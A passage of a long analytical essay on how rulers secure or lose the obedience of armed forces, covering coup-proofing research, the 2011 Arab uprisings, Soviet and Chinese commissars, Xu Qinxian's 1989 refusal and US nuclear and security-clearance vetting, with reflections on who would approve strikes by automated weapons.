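Researchers call the use of parallel forces against the army *counterbalancing*. Political scientist Erica De Bruin noted in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* that many older studies looked at rulers who had stayed in power. That makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing kept them there. Her *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) therefore combined data on security forces in many countries over time with 16 case studies that included failures. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where the ruler had counterbalanced the army.

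Her explanation is based more on jobs than on affection for the ruler. A new government may disband the old ruler's guard or demote its members, so they have a reason to resist whether or not they like him. Approvers whose posts exist only because of one ruler would have the same reason to keep consenting. Her cases gave much less support to the other possible explanation, that separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

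Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts. According to *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*, Hamilton College's summary of her article, creating a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Officers may resent the new force or decide to act before it becomes strong.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that, in De Bruin's 2020 book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, whereas new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. In her cases, militarised police served rulers well in Sierra Leone and Cuba, but Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita's militia in Mali did not prevent their overthrow. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars.

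She could not rule out reverse causation, since a ruler who senses a plot may create a new guard in response. Researchers also disagree about the deterrent effect. A later article also called *Coup-proofing* notes that Powell (2012) found fewer coup attempts where paramilitary forces existed but no effect from the number of ground combat organisations. The results seem to depend a good deal on which forces the researcher counts.

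If the pattern holds for machines, a ruler building an automated guard would be in the most danger in the year or so after he announces it. Ambitious officers can hope to transfer into a human guard, but an automated one has very few posts to offer them.

### When soldiers refuse or change sides

Approvers matter most when a ruler orders force against his own population, so research on defection during uprisings is more relevant here than research on coups, which come from officers who want power. Christoph Dworschak (2020) distinguished two reasons for dividing security forces. A ruler may want them to be able to fight each other, or may want each one trained and equipped for a different task, such as riot control or border defence. Dworschak compared many countries over several decades, counting a defection in each year of a campaign when part of the military, paramilitaries or police openly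 joined the opposition.

Dividing forces by task cut the likelihood of defection from 76% to 14% when an average country went from minimal to moderate specialisation, according to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* In earlier research, splitting forces to prevent a coup was associated with more defection. Dworschak attributes the difference to soldiers wanting to be on the winning side. Specialised troops expect to win, while troops whom the ruler has deliberately kept weak and divided expect to lose and have more grievances.

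The drop from 76% to 14% is an estimate from a statistical model, and governments with specialised forces probably differ from others in wealth and competence. Even so, the mechanism would help a ruler with automated weapons, because an approver who believes the machines will win has less reason to abandon him.

Disloyalty also takes forms other than open side-switching. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. A soldier can easily shirk by aiming high or arriving late, which avoids an open confrontation. An approver in the loop can likewise refuse by not answering requests.

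### Four uprisings in 2011

In 2011, four Arab rulers faced uprisings within a few weeks of each other. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents, while in Bahrain and Syria enough of the security forces kept shooting to keep the rulers in power.

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had kept the army small and relied on a much larger police force. When the police could not contain the protests, the army did not fight for him, and he fled on January 14. The army chief is popularly believed to have refused an order to fire on protesters, though later accounts dispute that he received one. In Egypt, the police lost control of the streets on January 28. The army moved in, announced on January 31 that it would not use force against the people, and took power when President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11.

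Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority, and the state had recruited its security forces mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners. In March 2011, after Saudi and Emirati forces had entered the country, Bahrain's security forces cleared the protesters' main camp, and they did not split. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad had succeeded his father as president, and his brother Maher led one of the core armoured units. Those units stayed loyal to Assad, but many Sunni soldiers deserted, and some of them formed an armed opposition that summer.

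Tunisia and Egypt also had presidential guards, so a parallel force cannot by itself explain the difference. A better explanation is that Tunisian and Egyptian soldiers could expect to keep their jobs under a new government, while Alawite officers in Syria and Sunni police in Bahrain had much more to lose. Foreign help also mattered, especially in Bahrain, and four cases are too few to separate these causes.

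In Syria, Assad's loyal core saved him in 2011 but was too small to hold the country through a long war. By 2015 he was admitting publicly that the army was short of men, and Iranian, Lebanese and Russian forces filled the gap. When rebels advanced in late 2024, his allies were weakened or busy elsewhere. The army collapsed in less than two weeks, and he fled to Moscow.

A small loop of appointees does not guarantee obedience. In Egypt, the generals who let Mubarak fall had risen under him and were few enough to meet in one room. His defence minister had served for about twenty years. South Korea's president also found, in December 2024, that appointment alone did little to secure loyalty.

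Mubarak's generals had to consider whether their conscripts would obey an order to fire, and whether the army would break apart if some disobeyed. That gave even a loyal general a reason to refuse the order. With an automated force, he would have had no conscripts to worry about, and it is hard to know what he would have done.

### Loyalists with fewer people beneath them

Regimes that try to prevent coups have repeatedly faced threats from the people they trusted most. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi Baath Party's security chief, nearly overthrew the government, largely because he ran the only security service. The regime created several afterwards. Saddam married two of his daughters to senior officials to tie them to the family, but both sons-in-law later defected.

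When Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, fell seriously ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. Hafez suspected that Rifaat wanted to succeed him, and in February 1984 he brought the special forces and part of an armoured division into the capital. During the standoff, which lasted about a month, sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly ordered their followers to leave Rifaat's units. After the brothers met, Rifaat gave way and later went into exile.

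The sheikhs could weaken Rifaat because his soldiers also listened to them. Nobody could have called away a fleet of drones that way. The month of waiting might also have been much shorter if neither brother had needed to persuade thousands of soldiers to move.

Automation therefore makes packing easier and makes each loyalist more dangerous to the ruler. Quinlivan quotes Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup, which starts when plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". Thirty-five people with authority over an automated army would be such a segment. A careful ruler would probably not let any one of them act alone. He might require joint approval from relatives and rivals who distrust each other, and have a separate agency watch them all.

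From outside, this could look like a strong safeguard because several officials would each hold a veto, but its purpose would be to protect the ruler from those officials.

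## Is a party officer's countersignature a second veto?

Rulers have long guarded against their own commanders by requiring a second signature. A *political commissar* is a party officer who works beside a military commander and supervises his loyalty. On paper, both must agree before a unit moves. The Soviet and Chinese armies have tried this arrangement for more than a century, and their record shows when a second signature adds a veto.

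### The second signature in the Red Army

In 1918 the Bolsheviks were building an army but had few trained officers, so they took on tens of thousands of former tsarist officers, many of whom had good reason to hate them. Leon Trotsky, who ran the new army, paired these officers with commissars. His order of April 1918 entitled a commissar to see the reports and letters the commander saw and to countersign his orders. An order from a military council, the small board that ran a large formation, had no force unless at least one commissar had signed it.

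The signature carried less power than this suggests. The commander alone was responsible for whether a plan made military sense. A commissar who thought an attack foolish had to let it go ahead and report his opinion to the next council up. He could hold back an operational order only if he had grounds to think its purpose was counter-revolutionary. He vouched for the commander's motives and was not asked to judge whether the party's own orders were lawful or wise.

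The party kept changing its mind about the system:

- **1925:** It began to merge the two jobs under the commander, since more commanders were now party members.
- **May 1937:** Stalin restored commissars to equal authority in the same month that his police arrested Marshal Tukhachevsky and began the great purge of the officer corps.
- **August 1940:** After a costly war against Finland, he put commanders in sole charge again.
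- **July 1941:** He brought the commissars back less than four weeks after Germany invaded, when whole Soviet armies were surrendering.
- **October 1942:** He abolished the system for good. Commissars became deputies to the commander, responsible for political work.

Stalin restored the second signature when he trusted his officers least, and removed it when he worried more about the damage it did to fighting. In May 1942 a German attack destroyed three Soviet armies in eastern Crimea in under two weeks. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, had spent months there as Moscow's representative, quarrelling with the front commander and interfering in his decisions. After the defeat, Stalin demoted both men.

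Stalin did not trust the commissars either. Jan Gamarnik, who headed them in 1937, shot himself that May when he was about to be arrested, and the purge killed many of his subordinates.

### Two leaders and a committee in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and it still has commissars. The Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *CHINA-LEADERSHIP* explains that each unit has two top leaders, a commander for military action and a commissar for political work. They hold equal rank from the regiment upwards. According to MyInd's *Nine senior military officers purged as Xi widens PLA crackdown*, commissars also oversee personnel, so they have a say in the careers of the officers they watch.

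A party committee in each unit is supposed to decide important questions collectively, usually with the commissar as its secretary and the commander as deputy secretary. The commander then carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part. In an emergency, PLA regulations allow the responsible officer to act at once, but the officer must report to the committee later and accept its judgment.

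A Chinese commander who wanted to move his troops without permission would have to win over or deceive a colleague of equal rank and a committee. But he would have much less power to keep them in place, as one general found in 1989.

### What Xu Qinxian refused

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation based near Beijing. In May 1989, as students occupied Tiananmen Square, China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping, decided to impose martial law. For decades people said Xu had refused to lead his troops into the capital, but the details were uncertain. In November 2025 a six-hour recording of his secret court-martial appeared online. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to March 17, 1990.

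The fullest record is China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), a Chinese transcript that its editors made from poor audio with the help of AI. On the afternoon of May 18, Xu left a Beijing hospital, where he had just passed a kidney stone, to receive orders at Beijing Military Region headquarters. His commissar, Wang Fuyi, had offered to go in his place, but the region insisted on the commander. The region's commissar, Liu Zhenhua, told Xu to bring 15,000 men with live ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing by May 20.

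Xu asked some practical questions and then objected. By his own account, he said that the protests were a political problem that needed a political solution. He thought the police and the Beijing garrison were enough, and that if the leaders had to use field troops, they should keep them in the suburbs as a deterrent. Protesters, bystanders and troublemakers would be mixed together, he said, and he asked whom his soldiers were supposed to shoot. He added that carrying out the task might bring a man merit or make him a criminal in the eyes of history. One witness remembered that the senior officers were too startled to speak for tens of seconds.

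Several officers testified that Xu then said he could not carry out the order and that the leaders should find someone else. Xu told the court he had said only that he was personally unwilling to take part, and that he believed the 38th as a unit should obey. He complained that the witnesses had made their statements months later, after many meetings about his case. When the judges pressed him on whether an army commander could opt out like that, he conceded that this amounted to not carrying out the order himself.

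Xu's testimony doesn't support the popular account that he refused because the order lacked the signature of Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, who opposed martial law. The editors' preface to the transcript repeats that account, but the order was oral, and Xu told the court that he had only suggested a written one to prevent mistakes. Torigian (2026) notes in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that some people in the military believed that Deng, Zhao and Yang Shangkun, the commission's other vice chairman, all had to sign. If that had been the rule, Zhao could have blocked the order. He refused to enforce martial law but accepted Deng's right to decide on it.

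### How the order went ahead without him

Under pressure from Liu and the others, Xu telephoned Wang Fuyi and passed on the order. Wang testified that Xu added that he could not command and told him, "As for who will command, you decide" (translated in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*, 2025). Wang wrote this down, then blotted it out with ink because he feared a leak would hurt morale.

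The region didn't rely on Xu's call. Its operations chief had already given Wang advance notice of the order. After the call, he telephoned the 38th to check that Xu had passed on the whole order, and then Liu Zhenhua telephoned as well.

Wang immediately convened the standing committee of the 38th's party committee. Its members planned the move to Beijing and discussed Xu, but the testimony contains no mention of them considering whether he might be right. One member recalled that they were furious and cursed him. Wang telephoned Xu several times that evening to try to persuade him, and early the next morning the leaders decided to send the deputy commissar, Wu Yunzhong, to the hospital.

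Xu gave in the next day. In the shorter English version of the trial published by Human Rights in China, he still refuses, but in the full transcript Wu testifies that Xu agreed to take part, and Torigian also reads the evidence that way. Xu even advised the officers to tell the men that they were going to keep order, not to suppress students, and to look after the ammunition and avoid traffic accidents.

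It was too late for Xu to change his mind, because Yang Shangkun had decided on the night of May 18 to strip him of command. On the morning of the 19th, Liu told Wang to cut off contact with Xu and keep him away from the troops. For some hours, then, the 38th's deputy commissar was still trying to persuade a commander whom the region no longer wanted.

A deputy commander of the 38th testified that the refusal had not affected the move at all and that the forward headquarters reached Beijing three hours early. He had reason to stress his unit's obedience, but the 38th did set out before crowds stopped it. According to another witness, its 15,000 men were blocked on the way by the evening of May 20, and more than 1,500 students had lain down in front of a column leaving its base at Baoding.

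The halt lasted two weeks. On the night of June 3 the 38th fought its way in from the west under a deputy commander, and many of the people killed died along its route. Xu had lost his post on May 23, and the court sentenced him to five years in prison.

His refusal may still have had some effect. Foreign news agencies reported it within hours, leaflets in the square called him a hero, and telegrams urged officers in other armies to follow his example. The region sent its deputy commissar and chief of staff to supervise the 38th, which took up senior officers' time during a crisis. By most accounts, the commander and commissar of the 28th Group Army both hesitated when crowds surrounded their column on June 4. The column stalled, and both men later lost their posts. So belonging to the same party did not guarantee that either officer would approve.

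### The refusals that might have worked

Xu's lawyers asked for leniency partly because his refusal had done so little. They listed three ways in which a commander might disobey a martial law order:

1. He passes it on and tells his superiors that he will not take part himself.
2. He pretends to obey and uses his position to obstruct his troops.
3. He keeps the order from his troops and leads them in resisting it.

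Xu's refusal was of the first kind. His superiors learned of it immediately and could appoint someone else, so the lawyers considered it the mildest. Only the other two kinds had much chance of keeping the 38th out of Beijing, and they would have brought a heavier punishment. The law therefore gave a commander the most reason to refuse in the way his superiors could most easily get around.

Even this mild form had no clear place in the criminal code, so the prosecutors used a clause that allowed punishment by analogy and compared Xu's offence to disobeying a combat order. Xu objected that in combat a soldier can tell who the enemy is. He also relied on a 1980 party rule that let members disagree with a decision and excused them from carrying it out if doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. He had feared bloodshed, and it happened. But the party's own military court interpreted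 the rule, and it did not apply the exception to him.

### Two signatures, one principal

An approver's *principal* is the person or body the approver answers to, usually whoever can appoint, promote, punish or dismiss them. When the rules require two approvers to agree, they hold two vetoes if they have different principals, but only one between them if they share a principal, because that principal can replace whichever one refuses.

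Xu and Wang answered to the same party leadership, and in May 1989 the rules let either of them pass on the order without the other's agreement. Having a commissar therefore made the commander's refusal easier to bypass.

A commissar is a real second veto on a commander's own plans, but adds almost nothing against an order from the party. If Xu had decided on his own to seize Beijing, he would have needed Wang and the committee to go along with it or fail to notice. Wang would have had strong reason to stop him and could have reported him directly to Liu Zhenhua.

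The prosecution's case shows how seriously the party took the possibility of a second principal. The indictment accused Xu of saying that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, should discuss the use of troops and that the state, not the party, should order it. Xu admitted that he had mentioned the Congress, since the constitution had made the army part of the state, but he insisted that he had named the party leadership first and had never questioned its command. Torigian thinks Xu's account is probably true. He adds that the leaders had feared losing control of the Congress, and that many in the party hoped an emergency session would find a peaceful solution. If the 38th had needed the consent of an officer who answered to the Congress, Deng would have had to win over or remove people outside his own chain of command.

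A legislature that does whatever the president wants is not a separate principal, and neither is a ministry whose head he can dismiss. The three officials who review American autonomous weapons all answer to the president. A useful test of whether approvers are separate is who could end each one's career after a refusal. If the same person could end all of their careers, extra signatures mainly protect that person from everyone else.

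### When the principal replaces both signers

Xi Jinping has chaired the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body, since 2012. In the past few years he has removed both commanders and commissars. In July 2023 he replaced the commander and the commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, on the same day, with officers from the navy and the air force.

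Xi then turned to the head of the commissar system. In November 2024 the party suspended Miao Hua, director of the commission's Political Work Department. Xi had promoted Miao to admiral in 2015, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Purges* (2025). In September 2025 the legislature removed four more generals from their seats, including Wang Chunning, commander of the People's Armed Police, according to Caixin Global's *China's top legislature ousts four more generals in widening anti-corruption campaign* (2025). The next month the party expelled Miao, Wang, the commission's vice chairman He Weidong and six others. Four of the nine were political officers, and another was the commander Xi had sent to clean up the Rocket Force two years earlier.

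Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, was next. His family had been close to Xi's since the revolution, and he was one of the few Chinese generals who had fought in a war. In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The legislature removed Zhang from the commission in late August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). The party expelled both men from its ranks and the army on September 21, as Xinhua announced in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

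The commission had seven members in 2022. At the end of October 2026 it had two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who is not related to Zhang Youxia. The party's Central Committee had just promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, where he is the only soldier. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* describes him as the army's former chief anti-corruption official, who oversaw investigations of senior officers.

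The other members had never held a veto, because the commission's rules give its chairman the final decision. But a general with his own reputation and long personal ties to Xi could probably tell him that a plan was bad. The purges' effect on obedience lower down is harder to judge. The Maritime Executive's *President Xi continues his purge of senior Chinese officers* argues that political loyalists are replacing professionals and that the PLA will become more willing to obey, but this is an opinion that outsiders cannot easily check. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) provides firmer evidence. It found in August that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many senior posts. An acting commander who hopes to be confirmed has an obvious reason not to refuse anything.

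The official reasons for the purges are mostly about corruption, and some of the charges may well be true. Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*, citing the overseas outlet Vision Times, says the notice about Zhang Youxia also accused him of disloyalty and forming factions. Xinhua's brief English report mentions only serious violations of discipline and law. Either way, Xi evidently did not think the commissars had kept the commanders honest or were honest themselves. Requiring a second signature also gives the ruler another person to watch.

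### The case for commissars

The case for commissars is that soldiers have the weapons, and a civilian government needs a way to learn early if a general is plotting against it. In April 1793 General Dumouriez, who commanded a French revolutionary army, arrested the deputies the elected National Convention had sent to remove him, and handed them to the Austrians. He then tried to lead his troops against Paris, but they wouldn't follow, and he fled. The Convention responded by posting deputies permanently with its armies. These deputies had wide powers and often abused them, but they represented an elected assembly against generals who might overthrow it.

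China's leaders make a similar argument about party rule. Torigian reports that Xi has said the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its party lost control of the army, and that the Chinese party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal. Judged by whether it kept the army loyal, the system worked in 1989. The army has also never taken power from the party since 1949, but commissars are not the only reason, because Chinese leaders have relied on parallel guard units too.

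Xu's refusal is also an awkward model for a democracy. An elected government that orders troops to protect parliament from an armed mob doesn't want a general to reply that the matter needs a political solution. A commander who picks which civilian orders to obey takes some power that voters gave to someone else. Most people admire Xu because he was right about the bloodshed, but a rule on refusing orders also has to work when the general is wrong.

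This is a good argument for having someone check the commander, but it doesn't show that the same person can check the government. The French deputies and Wang Fuyi had similar jobs. The important difference was that the Convention faced rivals, debate and, at least in principle, new elections, while Deng's party did not. A commissar passes on whatever restraint his superiors are under, so he is most dangerous where courts and voters don't limit the government.

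An automated force would strengthen the case for a second signature, because one operator in charge of a hundred armed drones could do more damage than a mutinous company. A government could reasonably require a second person's approval, much as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against a lone launch officer. But if both people answer to the head of government, the requirement protects him from a rogue operator and does little to stop him from abusing the force himself. In May 1989, citizens could still stop the 38th Group Army for two weeks by standing in front of its trucks, because the drivers didn't want to run them over.

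Germany's commissioner for the armed forces is an example of an overseer with a different principal. Parliament elects the commissioner for a five-year term. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without going through superiors, and the commissioner can inspect units unannounced and reports to parliament, but cannot stop an order. An officer with this kind of principal and a commissar's power to countersign orders would hold a real second veto. However, the officer might also use it to block lawful strikes for party reasons, and someone would have to staff the post around the clock.

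## When does vetting for reliability become a filter for loyalty?

A commissar watches a commander who already holds a post, but governments can also screen people before appointing them, and they have good reason to do so around dangerous weapons. But a test that keeps out unstable people may also keep out those who would refuse an unlawful order. The longest-running American example of such screening is the Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the 1960s and covers people who work with nuclear weapons.

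### How the nuclear programme screens people

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sorts posts by the harm their holders could do. Submarine commanders, bomber pilots, missile crews and people who handle launch authenticators hold "critical" posts. Most guards of nuclear weapons hold "controlled" ones, and clerks and cooks without access need no certification. The rules apply to soldiers, civilians and contractors, but not to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

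A certifying official, normally the person's commander, decides who gets in, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). The commander interviews the candidate, reads their background investigation and personnel file, and takes advice from a medical officer who has read their health records. Candidates must be dependable, emotionally stable and loyal to the United States, and have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Screening continues after certification through drug tests, a new investigation every five years and reports from colleagues. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

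The commander can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year. Permanent removal, called decertification, requires written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official then has another 15 to decide whether to uphold it. The reviewing official is usually not very independent, since they also screen and certify the certifying official. Removal is mandatory on some grounds, such as drug dealing, losing a security clearance, or the certifying official's own "loss of confidence" in the person's reliability, which could cover almost anything.

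Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, reports in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that the programme covered 119,625 people in 1975 and 66,510 in 1990. Annual removals fell from 5,128 to 1,900 over the same period, mostly because the programme had shrunk. The share of people removed each year also fell, from between 4 and 5% before 1984 to about 3%, and Abrams thinks drug testing was the main reason. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the roughly 66,000 removals in those 16 years, and "poor attitude or lack of motivation" for 15%, or about 10,000 people. Recent public totals are harder to find, but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 12,000 airmen in the programme in 2012.

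The programme deals with a real danger, but it misses some dangerous people. It had certified Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old technician on a missile submarine based at Bangor, Washington. In January 1990 he shot three people dead and then killed himself. The Navy later learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

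### What two keys protect against

Even a certified person is not allowed to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. The *two-person rule* requires at least two qualified people, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The manual also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification.

For land-based missiles, the rule went further. Abrams describes a system in which four officers in two separate underground capsules had to act before a missile could launch, and any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to inhibit the launch. A lone officer having a mental breakdown could therefore do very little.

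An unlawful order from the president is a different problem, because every crew receives it. A squadron has five capsules with two officers each, and any two crews are enough to launch. Suppose each officer independently refuses with probability 0.2. A given crew then turns its keys 64% of the time, and at least two of the five crews do so about 94% of the time. Refusals therefore block the launch about 6% of the time, compared with 59% if four named officers all had to agree. This calculation leaves out the inhibit command, which an objecting crew might try to use.

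The Air Force wanted the missiles to launch even if an attack destroyed some of the capsules, so it needed spare crews. Spare crews also make it easy to bypass a crew that refuses.

### Three officers who raised doubts

In March 1970 John VanderMolen, a first lieutenant with excellent reports from an intelligence post in Taiwan, began missile training in Illinois. An instructor told the class that anyone with qualms should say so at once. VanderMolen learned that American strategy might involve destroying large population centres and that launch officers would not know their targets. He reported his qualms, and a faculty board recommended returning him to intelligence work. A colonel assured him that removal from the course would keep him away from nuclear weapons but would not otherwise hurt his career.

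The Air Force cancelled Vandermolen's promotion to captain and discharged him in February 1971 because he had "expressed a doubt as to his ability to execute a missile launch order". The D.C. Circuit ordered his reinstatement in *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977), mainly because the faculty board had given him no lawyer, no transcript and no chance to call witnesses. The court did not decide whether the Air Force could discharge an officer for such a doubt.

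Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a missile officer in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. Launch codes could show that an order came from someone with the authority to give it, but not that it was legal.

According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force pulled Hering out of the class and told him the answer to his question was beyond his "need to know". He told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders and that he did not want to disobey one. The board recommended discharge, saying he had failed to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He left after two years of appeals and became a long-haul truck driver. Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the article, dedicated a book to Hering and openly sides with him, but the basic sequence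 of events is not in dispute.

In Hering's case, "reliable" meant willing to launch on an authentic order without first being satisfied that it was lawful. He had not refused anything, and no one had found him unstable or incompetent.

Captain Larry Tilley's case came closest to producing a ruling on the principle. The Air Force sent him to missile training against his wishes, and in January 1981 he objected on moral grounds to using nuclear weapons offensively. After learning in a briefing that an unprovoked first strike was against US policy, he said he could turn the key on a valid order. His superiors decertified him anyway, and the Air Force discharged him that November.

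The Air Force's records board unanimously thought the service should have moved the missile officer to other work instead of discharging him. An assistant secretary overruled the board, noting that the service had separated 49 missile officers on similar grounds in fiscal years 1979 to 1985. The U.S. Claims Court (1989) held the discharge arbitrary, because Air Force rules barred punishing someone merely for losing certification. The court reasoned that an officer who expected to lose his career for admitting a doubt would keep quiet, leaving the Air Force with less reliable crews.

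The court did not think Tilley had a right to serve in a missile silo. In a footnote, it left that assignment to the service and said a silo had no room for hesitation over an authentic order. This view is reasonable, because a launch officer has minutes to act and no access to the intelligence behind the order, and an enemy who expected crews to debate might be less deterred. But if crews should not judge an order's legality, someone with more time and information has to do so.

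The reliability standard for nuclear missile officers would be a bad one to copy for strike approvers, because a missile officer's task is to carry out a valid order, while an approver's is to consider refusing one. But a government that needed to vet approvers quickly might well borrow the nuclear vetting programme, since it is familiar and already has forms and trained staff.

### Clearances, and what courts will not review

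Approvers who see secret intelligence also need a security clearance, an official judgment that a person can be trusted with classified information. In the United States, agency adjudicators apply 13 published guidelines, including ones on allegiance, foreign ties, debt, drugs, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of secrets. They consider the whole person and resolve serious doubts against the applicant. The allegiance guideline covers loyalty to the United States, not the applicant's opinion of the president.

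Agencies used to recheck cleared people every several years, but computers now check police and other records continuously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* reports that these checks covered more than two million people, nearly half of everyone cleared, by January 2021.

Under President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 (1995), an agency that refuses or revokes a government employee's security clearance must give written reasons, as far as security allows, and let the employee reply. The employee can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head appoints the panel but can decide the appeal personally instead, and can withhold these procedures by certifying that they would damage national security. Contractors' employees can get a hearing before an administrative judge who works for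 the Defense Department.

Courts provide little check on clearance decisions. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a repair facility for Trident submarines in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of a drinking problem and past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board that reviews civil service dismissals could not review the Navy's judgment on the clearance itself. The board could check only whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job needed one, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures and whether it could have transferred him.

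In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court limited review of security clearance decisions. The majority reasoned that predicting whether someone will leak secrets takes experience that judges lack, and that the Constitution makes the president responsible for protecting those secrets. The same year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a gay man dismissed by the CIA bring constitutional claims. Judges still disagree about how to reconcile the two decisions. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to examine an FBI employee's claims that he lost his clearance because of discrimination and retaliation.

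If an approver's post requires a clearance, an agency can empty the post without dismissing the approver by revoking the clearance, even when the approver has a protected term of office.

### The 1953 order

The same kind of discretion did great damage in the 1950s. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, signed in April 1953, required agency heads to ensure that each person's employment was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" and listed "sexual perversion" among the things to look for. Over the following years the government dismissed or forced out thousands of gay men and lesbians. Historians often estimate at least 5,000, though the total is uncertain because many resigned to avoid exposure.

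The government's stated reason for dismissing gay employees was that foreign agents could blackmail them by threatening to expose them. But a Senate committee that investigated the risk in 1950 relied mainly on one case, Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. A Navy report in 1957 found no good evidence that gay personnel were a greater security risk than others. The policy also helped create the danger of blackmail, because the threat of dismissal gave a blackmailer power over the employee.

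On paper, permanent employees could see the charges and ask for a hearing. A hearing was little use to someone who was in fact gay, because the rule itself counted that against them. Clinton's 1995 order barred discrimination over sexual orientation in clearances, and the nuclear manual now forbids excluding people on that ground.

Most officials who ran the purge probably believed the risk was real, and they were not trying to produce obedience to Eisenhower. The purge is a useful warning because a vague standard, applied by people who shared a prejudice, removed thousands of capable employees without anyone having to intend a political purge.

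### Clearances revoked by name

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered that the clearances of about 50 former officials be revoked. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. The order accused them of using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. It also named John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and accused him of publishing sensitive information in his memoir.

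In March a presidential memorandum revoked access for 15 more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower in Trump's first impeachment. The only stated reason was that their access was no longer in the national interest. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that 37 current and former officials had lost their clearances at Trump's direction. She accused them of politicising intelligence or leaking it.

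Former officials have no right to classified information, and Biden cut off Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021, citing his erratic behaviour. Some of the accusations might also justify revoking a clearance if an adjudicator found them true. But the March memorandum involved no individual assessment, and several of the people it named had investigated, prosecuted or testified against Trump.

Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who investigated him. The government said the firms had harmed elections and national security. Four firms sued, and all four won in the federal trial court in Washington in May and June 2025. In Perkins Coie's case, Judge Beryl Howell found that the order punished the firm for its clients and its views. The government argued that *Egan* barred her from reviewing clearance decisions,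 but she said she could review a blanket measure against a firm without judging whether any particular lawyer deserved a clearance. The government appealed.

Zaid won a preliminary injunction on December 23, 2025. Judge Amir Ali barred the government from using the March memorandum to deny him access, but left agencies free to revoke his clearance for other reasons through their ordinary process. These rulings protect people when a president skips the procedure, but it would be much harder to stop a president who told an agency head to follow the procedure and use something like a late tax return as a pretext.

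Most of the people on these lists were not approvers, so the lists provide little direct evidence about who can refuse a strike. Their effect on officials still serving may matter more. An intelligence officer who reads the August list learns that an assessment the president disliked can end her career years later.

### Questions about the boss

News reports describe screening with more direct questions about loyalty. In January 2025 the Associated Press reported that the incoming administration was asking career staff at the National Security Council whom they had voted for. Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, had said he wanted people fully aligned with the president's agenda. In February *The Washington Post* reported that interviewers had asked candidates for intelligence and law enforcement posts whether the 2020 election was stolen and whether the attack on the Capitol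 was an inside job.

In July *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had given polygraph tests to senior employees and had asked some of them whether they had said anything negative about Kash Patel, the bureau's director. The FBI had earlier said it was using polygraphs because of serious leaks. All three reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and none shows how common the questions were.

Waltz's reason is fair for the council's staff, whose job is to help the president carry out his policies. It is much weaker for an FBI agent deciding whether there is enough evidence for an arrest, and weaker still for an officer deciding whether a strike is lawful.

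### Telling the two kinds apart

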